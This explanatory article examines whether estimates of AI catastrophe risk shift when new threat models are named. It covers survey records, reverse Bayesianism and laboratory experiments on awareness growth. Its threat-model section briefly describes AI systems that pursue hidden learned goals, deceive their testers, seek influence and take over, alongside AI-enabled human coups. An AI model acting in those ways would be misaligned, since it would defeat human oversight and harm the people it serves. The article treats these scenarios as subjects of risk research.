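# Estimates of AI catastrophe risk before and after new threat models were named

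## The records and the threat models they span

Since 2014, researchers have described a series of distinct ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Over roughly the same years, surveys, forecasting tournaments and expert panels have recorded how probable people think such a catastrophe is, and some well-known researchers have publicly given their own estimates. This raises the questions of whether people's estimates of the overall risk change when someone names a new threat, and whether the existing records would show such a change.

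### Terms

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability, such as a researcher's answer of "5%" when asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A threat model is a described path by which AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a terrorist group using an AI system to design a pandemic virus. Some authors call this a "risk scenario" or "failure mode". Most of the surveys concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

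Total risk is the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe by any path, as in "10% that AI ruins the future, one way or another". A scenario share is the probability that a given path was the cause, given that an AI catastrophe has happened, as in "if it does happen, 20% that it comes through a war". If people attribute each catastrophe to a single path, the shares add up to 100%, and the probability of catastrophe by a given path is the total risk multiplied by that path's share.

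Awareness growth occurs when someone considers a possibility for the first time. For example, someone who has only pictured machines seizing power by force might read an account of people gradually handing power over to them.

Total risk and scenario shares need to be recorded separately. Suppose a researcher puts total risk at 10% and gives sudden takeover by one AI system a 60% share of it, war 20% and everything else 20%, which makes their absolute risks 6%, 2% and 2%. She then reads about the slow handover of power. She may decide that she had vaguely covered it under "everything else", in which case she splits that share in two and her total stays at 10%. A record of her total alone would miss this change. Or she may decide that she had missed the scenario and add two percentage points, for a total of 12%. The share of sudden takeover then drops from 60% to 50%, although she thinks a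 takeover is as probable as before. Someone who had recorded only her shares would wrongly conclude that she had become less worried about takeover.

### New ideas and new evidence

The standard rule for learning from evidence is Bayes' rule. A person with a credence P(H) in a hypothesis H, who then observes evidence E, should move to

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Every term on the right side of Bayes' rule must have a value before the evidence arrives. Someone who has never thought of a path to catastrophe has no P(H) for it, not even a very small one, so they can't apply the rule to it. Philosophers and economists have proposed other rules for this case. The best known is reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged.

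If an essay that reports no experiment changes a reader's estimate, it does so only by adding to the dangers the reader can imagine. By contrast, a laboratory result showing that an AI system deceives its testers provides evidence about a danger that most people in the field already knew about.

Real publications mix argument with evidence. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues wrote about AI systems that carry a wrong goal into new situations, and they also trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Even a pure argument gives readers some evidence, because they learn that a respected researcher takes the danger seriously. If an estimate rises after publication, the cause could be the concept, the demonstration or the researcher's concern.

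### Threat models and fieldwork in date order

Early discussion centered on the scenario in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world. In "What failure looks like" (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two slower failures. In one, AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about. In the other, they acquire a drive for influence during training and later fail together. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in "Risks from learned optimization" (2019) that training could produce a model with an internal goal different from the one its designers trained it on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) and then Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) demonstrated goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in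 a new setting but uses them for the wrong end, as the coin-game agent did. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) named gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any seizure of power, until people no longer control any of them. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025) described AI-enabled coups, in which a small group of humans uses obedient AI systems to take over a state.

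The six threat models differ in kind. Learned optimization and goal misgeneralization explain how a system could end up with a bad goal, but the result could still be the takeover that Bostrom described. A reader persuaded by them has reason to raise an existing probability estimate, but perhaps no reason to add a separate one. Gradual disempowerment and coups describe different outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how widely outcomes vary even within the view that humanity will lose control. They range from a single system that cooperates until it strikes to people ceding control step by step as AI takes over their social functions.

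The list also omits war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI. People were discussing both by 2018, and a 2020 survey included them alongside scenarios from Bostrom and Christiano.

The estimates come from three groups of records. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which surveys researchers who publish at machine-learning venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 wave. Separate organisers surveyed specialists in AI safety in 2020, 2021 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. Both projects include superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions.

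| Date | Threat model named | Record: who answered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | |
| May–June 2016 | | ESPAI 2016: 352 authors, two venues |
| March 2019 | "What failure looks like" | |
| June 2019 | "Risks from learned optimization" | |
| August 2020 | | Specialist survey: 75 safety and governance researchers |
| 3–26 May 2021 | | Specialist survey: 44 people working on long-term AI risk |
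| Late May 2021 | Goal misgeneralization (Langosco, Koch and colleagues) | |
| June–August 2022 | | ESPAI 2022: 738 authors, two venues |
| June–October 2022 | | XPT: superforecasters and subject experts |
| October 2022 | Goal misgeneralization (Shah and colleagues) | |
| October 2023 | | ESPAI 2023: 2,778 authors, six venues |
| 2024 | | ESPAI 2024: 1,580 authors |
| January 2025 | Gradual disempowerment | |
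| April 2025 | AI-enabled coups | |
| 2025 onwards | | LEAP: AI experts, superforecasters, members of the public |
| February 2026 | | Specialist survey: 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk |

The dates are those of publication, and an idea may have circulated for years before anyone published it under a name.

The most awkward feature of these records is the gap between the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI waves, during which both of the 2019 threat models and the first paper on goal misgeneralization appeared. Christiano's essay came out almost three years after the earlier wave and more than three years before the later one, so any change between the waves could reflect the essay or other events in those six years. The specialist surveys of 2020 and 2021 fall within the gap, but both came after the 2019 publications, and neither has a counterpart from before them.

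The record is a little better for *Superintelligence*, because some polls predate it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a brief questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Its results can't serve as a baseline for ESPAI 2016, which used different questions and different respondents. Bostrom was also evidently already asking experts about superintelligent machines before his book came out.

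The naming of goal misgeneralization is the only one with waves of the same survey fairly close on both sides. Shah and colleagues published on it in October 2022, about two months after one ESPAI wave closed and a year before the next. Any effect of this naming is still among the hardest to isolate, because the idea had already been in print for over a year and other things changed between the waves. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, during the fourteen months that AI Impacts calls "eventful", and the organisers expanded the pool of invited authors from two venues to six.

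For the two threat models named in 2025, an ESPAI wave provides earlier estimates, and LEAP and the 2026 specialist survey provide later ones, but these are different instruments. LEAP began in the same year that both threat models were named, so it has no long baseline from before either. The interval between ESPAI 2023 and ESPAI 2024 may be a useful comparison because none of the six names first appeared in it. A shift between those waves would suggest that estimates can move without a new name.

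### Whether a question covers the new path

Even a well-timed survey can't show the effect of a new threat model if its question excludes that threat model. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI, 2023) randomly assigned respondents different versions of the total-risk question. One version covered the chance that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it as permanently and severely. Another covered the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause the same outcome. A coup with obedient AI could count under the first version if the respondent thinks that rule by a handful of people disempowers humanity. It hardly counts under the second, because someone controls the AI throughout.

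The specialist surveys differ in the same way. One of the two questions in 2021, repeated in the discussion under *Existential risk from AI survey results*, was about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted, so learning about AI-enabled coups would have given a respondent no reason to revise that answer. In the same discussion, one of the organisers of the 2020 survey gives its much wider definition, which includes a humanity that survives but, through poor use of AI, falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. That definition covers gradual disempowerment. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that the 2026 question covers "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and does not mention AI, so strictly speaking a nuclear war or a natural pandemic would count too. The three surveys measure different quantities,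 so it would be a mistake to compare their results directly even if the same people had answered all of them.

### Four types of record

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, in which the organisers ask different people the same question at several dates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the team writes to every author it can reach from the chosen venues, doesn't mention risk in the invitation, and has kept the questions almost entirely identical from wave to wave. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 wave in full. Stable wording is a strength because it rules out changes in the questions as an explanation for changes in the answers. A composition effect remains possible, in which the group's average moves because its members have changed, even though nobody has changed their mind. Machine learning grew very fast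 between 2016 and 2024, and many authors in the later waves cannot have been publishing at the time of the first.

A matched panel deals with this by asking the same people again. LEAP has this design, and the XPT had it on a small scale, since participants gave forecasts, argued over them in teams and then forecast again within a few months. If a panel member's estimate of total risk rises from 10% to 12%, that person has changed their estimate, and the organisers can ask why. However, members drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Being asked about catastrophe every few months may also make people think about it more than they otherwise would. A panel can reveal a response to a new threat model only if its organisers asked the relevant question both before and after the threat model was named.

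A one-off survey ordinarily measures only current views, but organisers can also ask respondents to recall earlier ones. In 2020 the organisers of the specialist survey asked how respondents' probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario had changed since their first year in the field. This captures change within a person with little extra effort, but it depends on memory, and people tend to recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. It also leaves out everyone who had since left the field, perhaps because they had stopped worrying. The surveys of 2021 and 2026 each supply a single reading, and they do not form a repeated cross-section with the 2020 survey because the organisers drew on different circles and worded the question differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts selection of respondents and framing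 of questions among the well-documented biases of expert surveys, and both differ across these three surveys.

Individual statements are the probabilities, often labelled "P(doom)", that named people give publicly in interviews, essays and posts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with two researchers at opposite ends of the scale, Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Such statements have an exact date and an identifiable author, and sometimes include reasons, which almost no survey answer does. If the same person gives a figure before and after a threat model is named and says what changed, that is close to the ideal observation. But people choose when to speak, which event to estimate and over what time span. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's figure for the next ten years. Comparing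 it with an ESPAI answer would mean comparing the death of everyone within a decade with extinction or disempowerment at any date.

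## What theory says should happen to an estimate

Reverse Bayesianism constrains how the old probabilities relate to one another, but largely leaves open how a new threat model should change total risk. Economists and philosophers have argued about the rule for more than a decade.

### Why Bayes' rule gives no answer

Bayes' rule works by elimination. Suppose a detective gives three suspects a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being guilty, then learns that the third was abroad. She crosses him off and divides the other two figures by 0.8, which gives 62.5% and 37.5%. This procedure cannot add a fourth suspect. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), starts from this limitation, that under Bayes' rule the set of possibilities a person considers can shrink but never grow.

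Not having thought of a possibility is different from giving it a probability of zero. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, explains that Bayes' rule multiplies by the earlier probability, so a theory that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. A physicist who gave general relativity zero on first hearing of it could never come to believe it. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain that it won't happen and would bet her entire wealth on that, whereas someone who has never thought of the event has no view on whether it will happen.

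### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø's rule runs the elimination backwards. Let P be a person's credences before the discovery and P' her credences after it. For any two old possibilities E and F that she thought possible,

P'(E) / P'(F) = P(E) / P(F).

Under reverse Bayesianism, a forecaster who thought E three times as probable as F before learning of a new possibility still does afterward. The probability she gives the new possibility comes from all the old ones, in proportion to how probable she thought each was. If she later ruled out the new possibility, Bayes' rule would return her to her original credences, which explains the theory's name.

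Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their model, a person has several acts available, and a "state" specifies which consequence each act would have. Two acts and two consequences make four states. If she discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, four of them old. If she instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. For new consequences, the crucial assumption is that a discovery doesn't change her preferences between options that differ only in the old states. This assumption and the standard axioms of expected utility theory together imply the constant ratios. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, later derived the same rule without expected utility, so the evidence that people violate that theory doesn't refute the rule. Economists have begun to test in the laboratory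 whether people follow it.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility gets. Karni and Vierø accept this, and reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't specify starting credences either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but anyone who wants to predict a change in total risk still lacks the most important number, the probability of the new possibility.

*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) fills part of the gap by assuming that the outcome of one act has no bearing on the outcome of another, as with separate slot machines. Suppose a player believes that machine 1 always pays a small prize, while machine 2 pays a small prize with probability 70% and a large one with probability 30%. The player then discovers that machine 1 can also pay a large prize, and does so 10% of the time. Reverse Bayesianism shrinks the probabilities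 of the two old states to 63% and 27%, but allows any division of the new 10%. Independence requires dividing it in the same proportions as the old states, which gives 7% to "large prize from 1, small from 2" and 3% to "large prize from both".

Someone still has to supply the 10%. Act independence only determines how the new possibility's probability is divided among finer combinations, and it fails whenever acts share a cause. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex, where both risks depend on how common the virus is. Different paths to an AI catastrophe would probably share causes too, such as inadequate testing by developers.

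### Expansion and refinement

The effect on total risk depends on where the new possibility fits among the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate this with a person wondering what film her local cinema is showing, who has considered only thrillers and comedies. Her awareness grows by expansion if she realises that the film might be a drama, which is not on her list. The film will be in French or German, and if she realises that the language might be easy or difficult, her awareness grows by refinement, because she is splitting possibilities she already had.

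The table applies the rule to two people who both start with a total risk of 10% and then read about a new path, C. One lists only named paths and gives C 5%. The other also has an entry for "other catastrophe" and assigns half of that entry to C.

| | Expansion: before | Expansion: after | Refinement: before | Refinement: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 85.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Path A | 6% | 5.7% | 5% | 5% |
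| Path B | 4% | 3.8% | 3% | 3% |
| Path C | not considered | 5% | not considered | 1% |
| Other catastrophe | no entry | no entry | 2% | 1% |
| **Total risk** | **10%** | **14.5%** | **10%** | **10%** |

Suppose an estimate gives 90% to "safe" and 10% to catastrophe, and a newly named threat, C, is then given 5%. If every old entry shrinks by a twentieth to make room, 4.5 of C's 5 points come from "safe", and total risk rises to 14.5%. In general, if total risk was r and a new path to catastrophe gets probability c, total risk becomes r + c(1 − r). If C had instead been a newly imagined way for things to go well, total risk would have dropped to 9.5%.

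In the refinement, C takes its probability only from the entry that already contained it. The philosopher Richard Bradley states this explicitly in his version of the rule, which Mahtani (2020) illustrates with a weather forecast in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. A person who gives 20% to "cold and cloudy", and then realises that such a day could be humid or not humid, should keep the 20% and divide it between those two cases. If she instead thinks of mist, which she had left out, her old figures must fall so that mist can have some probability. But if she thought "rainy and cold" four times as probable as "snowy and cold", she should still think so.

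The rule causes trouble for total risk because almost anyone can divide the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". These two possibilities cover everything, so every new path to catastrophe is a refinement of the first. If the ratio of their probabilities has to stay fixed and they have to add up to 100%, neither can change. The woman in the expansion columns could have applied the rule to this coarser division and stayed at 10%. Steele and Stefánsson see the difficulty and limit the rule to "basic" propositions, which contain no "not". They point out that it would otherwise freeze a person's credence in everything she had already considered. But then the answer depends on whether she thinks of survival as a possibility in its own right or merely as the absence of catastrophe, and they accept that the rule depends on such choices.

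So reverse Bayesianism alone predicts neither a rise in total risk nor stability. In both halves of the table, the ratio between the paths that were already named does not change. A to B stays at 3 to 2 in the expansion and at 5 to 3 in the refinement. A test of the rule on AI estimates would have to check whether the ratios between previously named paths stay constant.

### When a new possibility bears on old ones

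Steele and Stefánsson argue that even this ratio can change. Suppose the woman thinking about the cinema considers a thriller and a comedy equally probable. It then occurs to her that the film's language might be easy or difficult. She expects easy language because she thinks the owner is rather simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so she now thinks a thriller is more probable. They give no figures, but suppose she gives easy language a probability of 80% and thinks that 70% of easy films and 40% of difficult ones are thrillers. Her credence in a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%. She has received no new evidence, and she doesn't seem irrational.

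This is a pure refinement, so it counts against Bradley's version too. It also means that even someone who treats every new path as a form of "catastrophe" can reasonably change their estimate of total risk. For example, a reader who had assumed that nobody would willingly give up control to machines might learn of gradual disempowerment, notice how strong the commercial incentives are, and conclude that catastrophe is more likely than she had thought.

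One defense of the rule is that the woman is merely correcting sloppy reasoning, since she knew all along what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she lacked the idea that connects the owner to the genre. This seems right, because nobody can reason with a distinction they have never drawn. Another defense is that "thriller" expresses a different proposition once she has thought about language, so no old ratio has changed. But as Mahtani remarks, the rule would have no content if every growth in awareness replaced the old propositions with new ones.

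A more promising reply splits the change into two steps. First the woman becomes aware of the language levels and keeps her ratios, and then she thinks about the owner and revises them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, because she learns nothing between the two. However, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, suggest a way to look for such steps. They describe an injured athlete who thinks that, if he takes a painkiller, he is equally likely to compete again next month or next year. He then discovers that the drug is addictive, which rules out competing next month and introduces the possibility that he will never compete again. Their extended rule preserves ratios only among the old possibilities that remain. To find out whether he makes both changes at once or one after the other, they propose eliciting his odds immediately after the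 discovery and again later. The extended rule doesn't cover the cinema case, because the woman rules out neither genre, but the proposed experiment could also test the two-step reply there. A survey that reaches people months after a publication could not, because it would record only their final estimates.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay fixed when the new one is irrelevant to the comparison between them. That is plausible, but someone has to judge relevance first, and the rule provides no way to do so. Romanovskiy also offers counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism but keeps it as one part of a general procedure for revising credences, on the ground that it makes the smallest change the new idea requires.

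### The tenant and the coin

Mahtani objects that two situations with the same formal structure can call for opposite responses. In her main example, you are staying at a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it is 50% likely to be the landlord and 50% likely to be Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give 50% to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If all the old ratios must stay fixed, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The sensible response is to lower the probabilities for the landlord and Bob equally, perhaps to 40% each, and give the other tenant 20%. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises from 50% to 60%.

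Suppose you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that its tails side always shows a lion. You give 50% to heads and 50% to the lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 50%, and Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's. An earlier proposal by Steele and Stefánsson, which exempts from the rule any pair of possibilities that the new one affects unequally, allows the right answer in the flat example. But in the coin example it requires heads and the lion to stay equally probable, so giving Stonehenge any probability pushes heads below 50%. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule can get both cases right.

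How much a new threat model should change an estimate of total risk depends on how the forecaster reached that estimate. A forecaster who arrived at 10% by adding up the disasters she could picture has a reason to go higher when a new one is named. Another might have arrived at 10% from a general argument, for example about how species fare when a more capable one appears. For him, the new threat model mostly adds detail about how a catastrophe he has already counted could happen, so it gives him little reason to raise his estimate. Readers of a survey that records only the 10% can't tell which kind of forecaster gave it.

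Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. If the singer shouted something that revealed he was another tenant, a first-time visitor to what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had often stayed in the same cosy flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so their reactions must differ because of dispositions they already had. Mahtani suggests that these dispositions determine how their credences should change, though she only sketches how this would work. If she is right, in many apparent cases of awareness growth people are noticing what they were already disposed to believe.

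### Whether to keep a catch-all

A person can make some of these dispositions explicit by reserving probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires such a catch-all. Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists include one among their hypotheses, and Chloé de Canson has argued that a rational person must have one. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all is always coherent, because "none of the above" means everything except the listed items, and a person who can't survey everything may not know what she is assigning a probability to. They concede that people can have credences in quite vague propositions, but deny that anyone has shown that rationality requires them to.

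Romanovskiy holds that a person may include a catch-all, but that the arguments for always including one fail. He also argues against giving it a definite probability, partly because updating it by Bayes' rule would require knowing how probable the evidence would be if some unknown theory were true. On his view, a careful survey respondent might reasonably decline to give a percentage for "other scenarios". The worry about coherence is less serious for an entry such as "other AI catastrophe" than for "some other theory of physics", though, because the respondent at least knows what kind of outcome it covers.

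Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, assign a probability to the catch-all. Their earlier model describes people who never expect to be surprised, however often they have been before. In the 2014 model, a person adds "none of the above" to the consequences she knows about. For example, she might be choosing between an established medicine and a newly approved one, either of which could succeed, fail, or do something nobody has imagined. Karni and Vierø infer the probability she gives to unimagined consequences from the bets she would accept on something unforeseen happening.

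When she discovers a new consequence, the ratio rule applies separately to two groups of possibilities. The first group contains those she could already describe fully. The second contains those she could not, with each counted together with everything it has since split into. The rule does not fix the ratio between the two groups. How that ratio changes depends on what Karni and Vierø call her sense of ignorance. As explorers mapped the Earth, the sense of ignorance shrank because fewer regions remained to be discovered. The discovery of the structure of DNA answered some questions but raised so many others that scientists could reasonably think themselves more ignorant than before.

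Total risk depends heavily on how much probability is left in "other" after a new path is named. The man from the refinement columns starts with safe at 90%, A at 5%, B at 3% and other catastrophe at 2%. The next table shows the results if he gives the new path C 1% and leaves different amounts in "other", with the remaining entries scaled in proportion.

| What remains in "other" | Safe | A | B | C | Total risk |
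|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%: C was most of what he had feared | 90.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1%: C came wholly out of "other" | 90% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| 2%: as much remains unknown as before | 89.1% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 3%: there must be more that he has missed | 88.2% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 1% | 11.8% |

All four rows satisfy both ratio rules. If the sense of ignorance stays constant or grows, the known possibilities must lose probability, and since most of that comes from "safe", total risk rises. If it shrinks, Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't determine whether total risk rises or falls. The simple refinement, which leaves total risk unchanged, is one special case. To find out which row describes a real person, someone would have to ask him about "other" before and after he heard of C.

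### Ideas that change a whole outlook

All these rules assume that the person still trusts her old ratios. Schipper questions this for what he calls transformative ideas, a term he adapts from the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on experiences that change a person. If her credences rest on a picture of the world that turns out to be missing a large piece, it isn't obvious why she should keep the ratios between them. *Superintelligence* might have introduced such an idea to a reader who had only ever thought of AI as a tool, but a fourth variety of takeover would probably not be one.

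In Schipper's proposal, a person has several candidate sets of credences and acts on the one in which she has most confidence. When she becomes aware of something new, she revises every candidate by reverse Bayesianism and again acts on the one in which she has most confidence. Schipper shows that even slight doubt can lead her to switch. Suppose she has 90% confidence in a candidate on which E and F are equally probable, and 10% in one on which E is twice as probable as F. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't fix the probability of the new possibility, so each candidate can have many permissible revisions. If she divides her 90% evenly among ten revisions of the first candidate, each gets 9%. If she considers only one revision of the second, it keeps the full 10%, and she acts on it. An observer would see her ratio of E to F change from 1:1 to 2:1, although every revision preserved the ratio in the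 candidate it came from.

Her credence in E jumps only because she chooses a single candidate. If she averaged the candidates, weighted by her confidence in each, her credence would be about 52% both before and after. People may well commit to one picture of the world at a time, as Schipper assumes, but this assumption makes his account hard to refute. A reader who abandoned her old ratios after *Superintelligence* could always have had a small doubt about them beforehand that nobody had asked her about.

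## Laboratory experiments on unforeseen possibilities

A test of reverse Bayesianism needs a person's credences from just before and after a surprise, and an experimenter can collect both. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) did so in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, which they describe as the first experimental study of its kind. Several versions of the paper have circulated since 2020, but all are based on the same two experiments, so they count as one study.

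### Ratios before and after a surprise

The first experiment used a real urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. The 344 participants, at universities in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe, did not know these numbers. They watched 20 draws with replacement and then stated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then revealed a second urn and drew from it a ball with a new prize, worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. They tipped its 15 balls into the first urn and asked for the probabilities of all three prizes. Participants earned €18.40 on average, under a payment rule that made honest estimates the most profitable.

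The true probabilities of the two old prizes fell from 40% and 60% to 32% and 48%, which left their ratio at 2 to 3. Average estimates fell by 8 to 10 percentage points for the smaller prize and 11 to 14 for the larger, close to the correct 8 and 12. The ratio between the estimates changed by at most 0.04 on average in any version of the experiment. Becker and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no change" and "some change", because a study can fail to find a change if it is too small. The Bayes factors favoured no change in the ratio by between 7 to 1 and 16 to 1.

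The result was less clear in one version, where the new prize was the high one and the experimenters had warned people that new balls might be added. Of its 100 participants, 61 moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other. The imbalance was statistically significant, but most shifts were tiny. Across all versions, only 68 of 343 people kept their ratio exactly constant, so the rule describes the average much better than it describes most individuals, whose errors largely cancelled out.

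The second experiment let 174 participants at the University of Warwick discover new possibilities for themselves. Each participant drew 30 marbles, one at a time and with replacement, from each of four virtual urns of 100 marbles. Each urn held two, three or four colours, but participants did not know how many. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen and how many were of colours they had not seen. They could win £6 on each urn and earned £16.87 on average. Becker and colleagues had planned to recruit 300 people but could not because of the pandemic.

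They compared the ratios between old colours immediately before and after a new colour appeared. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change after correction for the number of tests. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. Some of the confidence intervals are wide, and in conference slides from 2023 the same team pooled the three ratios from the first urn's fourth colour and got an interval that just excludes zero (−0.64 to −0.03), although that result is not significant after correction either.

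Ratios stayed exactly constant in 498 of the 1,169 cases, but in 320 of those the participant changed none of their old estimates, perhaps because a button on the screen filled in the previous answer. The first version of the paper (2020) described a large proportion of participants as apparently perfect reverse Bayesians. The 2022 version counts the unchanged estimates separately and leaves open whether people follow the rule or only behave as if they did.

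Reverse Bayesianism and inattention both predict no change in the ratio, so an unchanged ratio cannot distinguish between them. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, acknowledges this problem and registers a follow-up to address it. The 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three urns, knowing that the contents might change partway through, after the 30th, 20th or 10th draw. Half of them also knew that any new mixture would contain five equally common colours. An attentive participant should have given up the old ratios once the draws began to look different.

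*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), the published version of the research by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, reports that people keep the ratios between their old probabilities when the new world contains the old one, but eventually replace their whole picture of the world when a change of regime is possible. This makes it less likely that inattention alone explains the earlier results. It also fits Steele and Stefánsson's condition that the new possibility be irrelevant to the old comparison. Participants in the Heidelberg urn experiment could see that the new possibility was irrelevant because the old balls stayed where they were.

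### When a new cause competes with an old one

Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024), in *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology*, studied a case in which the new possibility does bear on the old ones. You remember a forecast that rain was unlikely, and in the morning you find the lawn wet. Then you learn that your neighbour has a sprinkler that occasionally comes on by accident. The question is how probable it now is that it rained.

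Under their theory, a person should adopt the most even spread of probability that fits everything she knows, called the maximum entropy distribution. When she learns of a new cause, she recalculates from the beginning, as though she had always known about it. Suppose the probability of rain is 15%, rain almost always wets the lawn, and the lawn is wet on 5% of dry nights. Seeing a wet lawn then raises the probability of rain to about 78%. Learning that a sprinkler exists should not change that figure, because the 5% already covered every cause other than rain. Learning that the sprinkler was on should lower the probability of rain to about 19%.

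Fuchs and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, with 237 and 288 people, paying a flat £6.66 an hour regardless of their answers. Participants read four such stories, with the probabilities given in words. Some knew both causes from the start, while others learned of the second partway through. In the first experiment, the two groups gave similar answers overall, as the theory predicts, though a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two groups agree. For the larger second experiment, the paper reports almost identical test statistics, including the same degrees of freedom. This looks like an error, so counting that comparison as a replication would be unwise.

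More interestingly, people who had heard of the sprinkler but did not yet know whether it had been on lowered their probability of rain. The drop was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.16) but was in the second (p = 0.003). Rain and no rain are both old possibilities, so the ratio between them changed after a refinement, much as in Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example. The drop also suggests that people had not fully allowed for causes they hadn't thought of.

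A registered Danish experiment would compare refinement and expansion directly, using bets instead of stated probabilities. Participants bet on whether a green or a blue ball will be drawn from a sealed bag, without knowing the proportions of each colour, and are paid according to the draw. One group then learns that blue balls can be light or dark (refinement), and the other learns of a new colour, brown (expansion). If only one of these discoveries changes people's preference between green and blue, a single rule for all awareness growth will not describe their behaviour.

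### Probability held back for surprises

In the Heidelberg and Karlsruhe experiment, participants' answers did not have to add up to 100%, so anyone who expected an unknown prize could leave a gap by giving a lower total. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants left no gap. This is reasonable for those who had heard that the urn contained "two and only two prizes". But only six of the 193 people warned that new balls might arrive left a gap. Even after the new urn appeared, when other new prizes were still possible, only 27 of them did.

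When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the original urn, people who had received the warning asked for about 137 tokens, while the others asked for about 110. The warned group apparently attached some value to the unknown and hoped for a good surprise, even though their stated probabilities allowed for none. Becker and colleagues caution that people generally ask higher prices for more uncertain prospects. Even so, probabilities that add up to 100% are poor evidence that someone expects no surprises.

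When participants in the Warwick experiment were asked directly about unseen colours, they gave them substantial probability. The average probability started high and fell by about 0.7 points with each draw and 8.4 with each new colour. About a third of participants still expected another colour after the last draw. The explicit question is a likely reason the results differed from those of the other experiment, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

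People who had been surprised more often were no more cautious later. Half the Warwick participants began with a four-colour urn and half with a two-colour one, and the two groups held back almost the same amount in later urns. In Karni and Vierø's terms, each new colour usually reduced participants' sense of ignorance about the current urn, but starting with a more varied urn did not increase it for the next one.

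### The effect of a longer list

Before the fourth colour appeared in the first Warwick urn, participants reserved an average of 19.6 marbles for unseen colours. After it appeared, they gave the new colour almost nine marbles and still reserved 18.6 for unseen colours, so the combined total rose from 19.6 to 27.4. The reserve should have fallen by roughly the number given to the new colour, because it had previously covered that colour too.

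Becker and colleagues attribute much of this to unpacking, the tendency to give a category more probability when it is divided into named parts. They note that the proportional rise was greatest for the colours discovered last, when there should have been least left to learn. However, the experiment does not isolate unpacking, because participants had just drawn a marble of the new colour, which is evidence that unseen colours were more common than they had thought. The same rise in marbles is also proportionally larger when the reserve is smaller.

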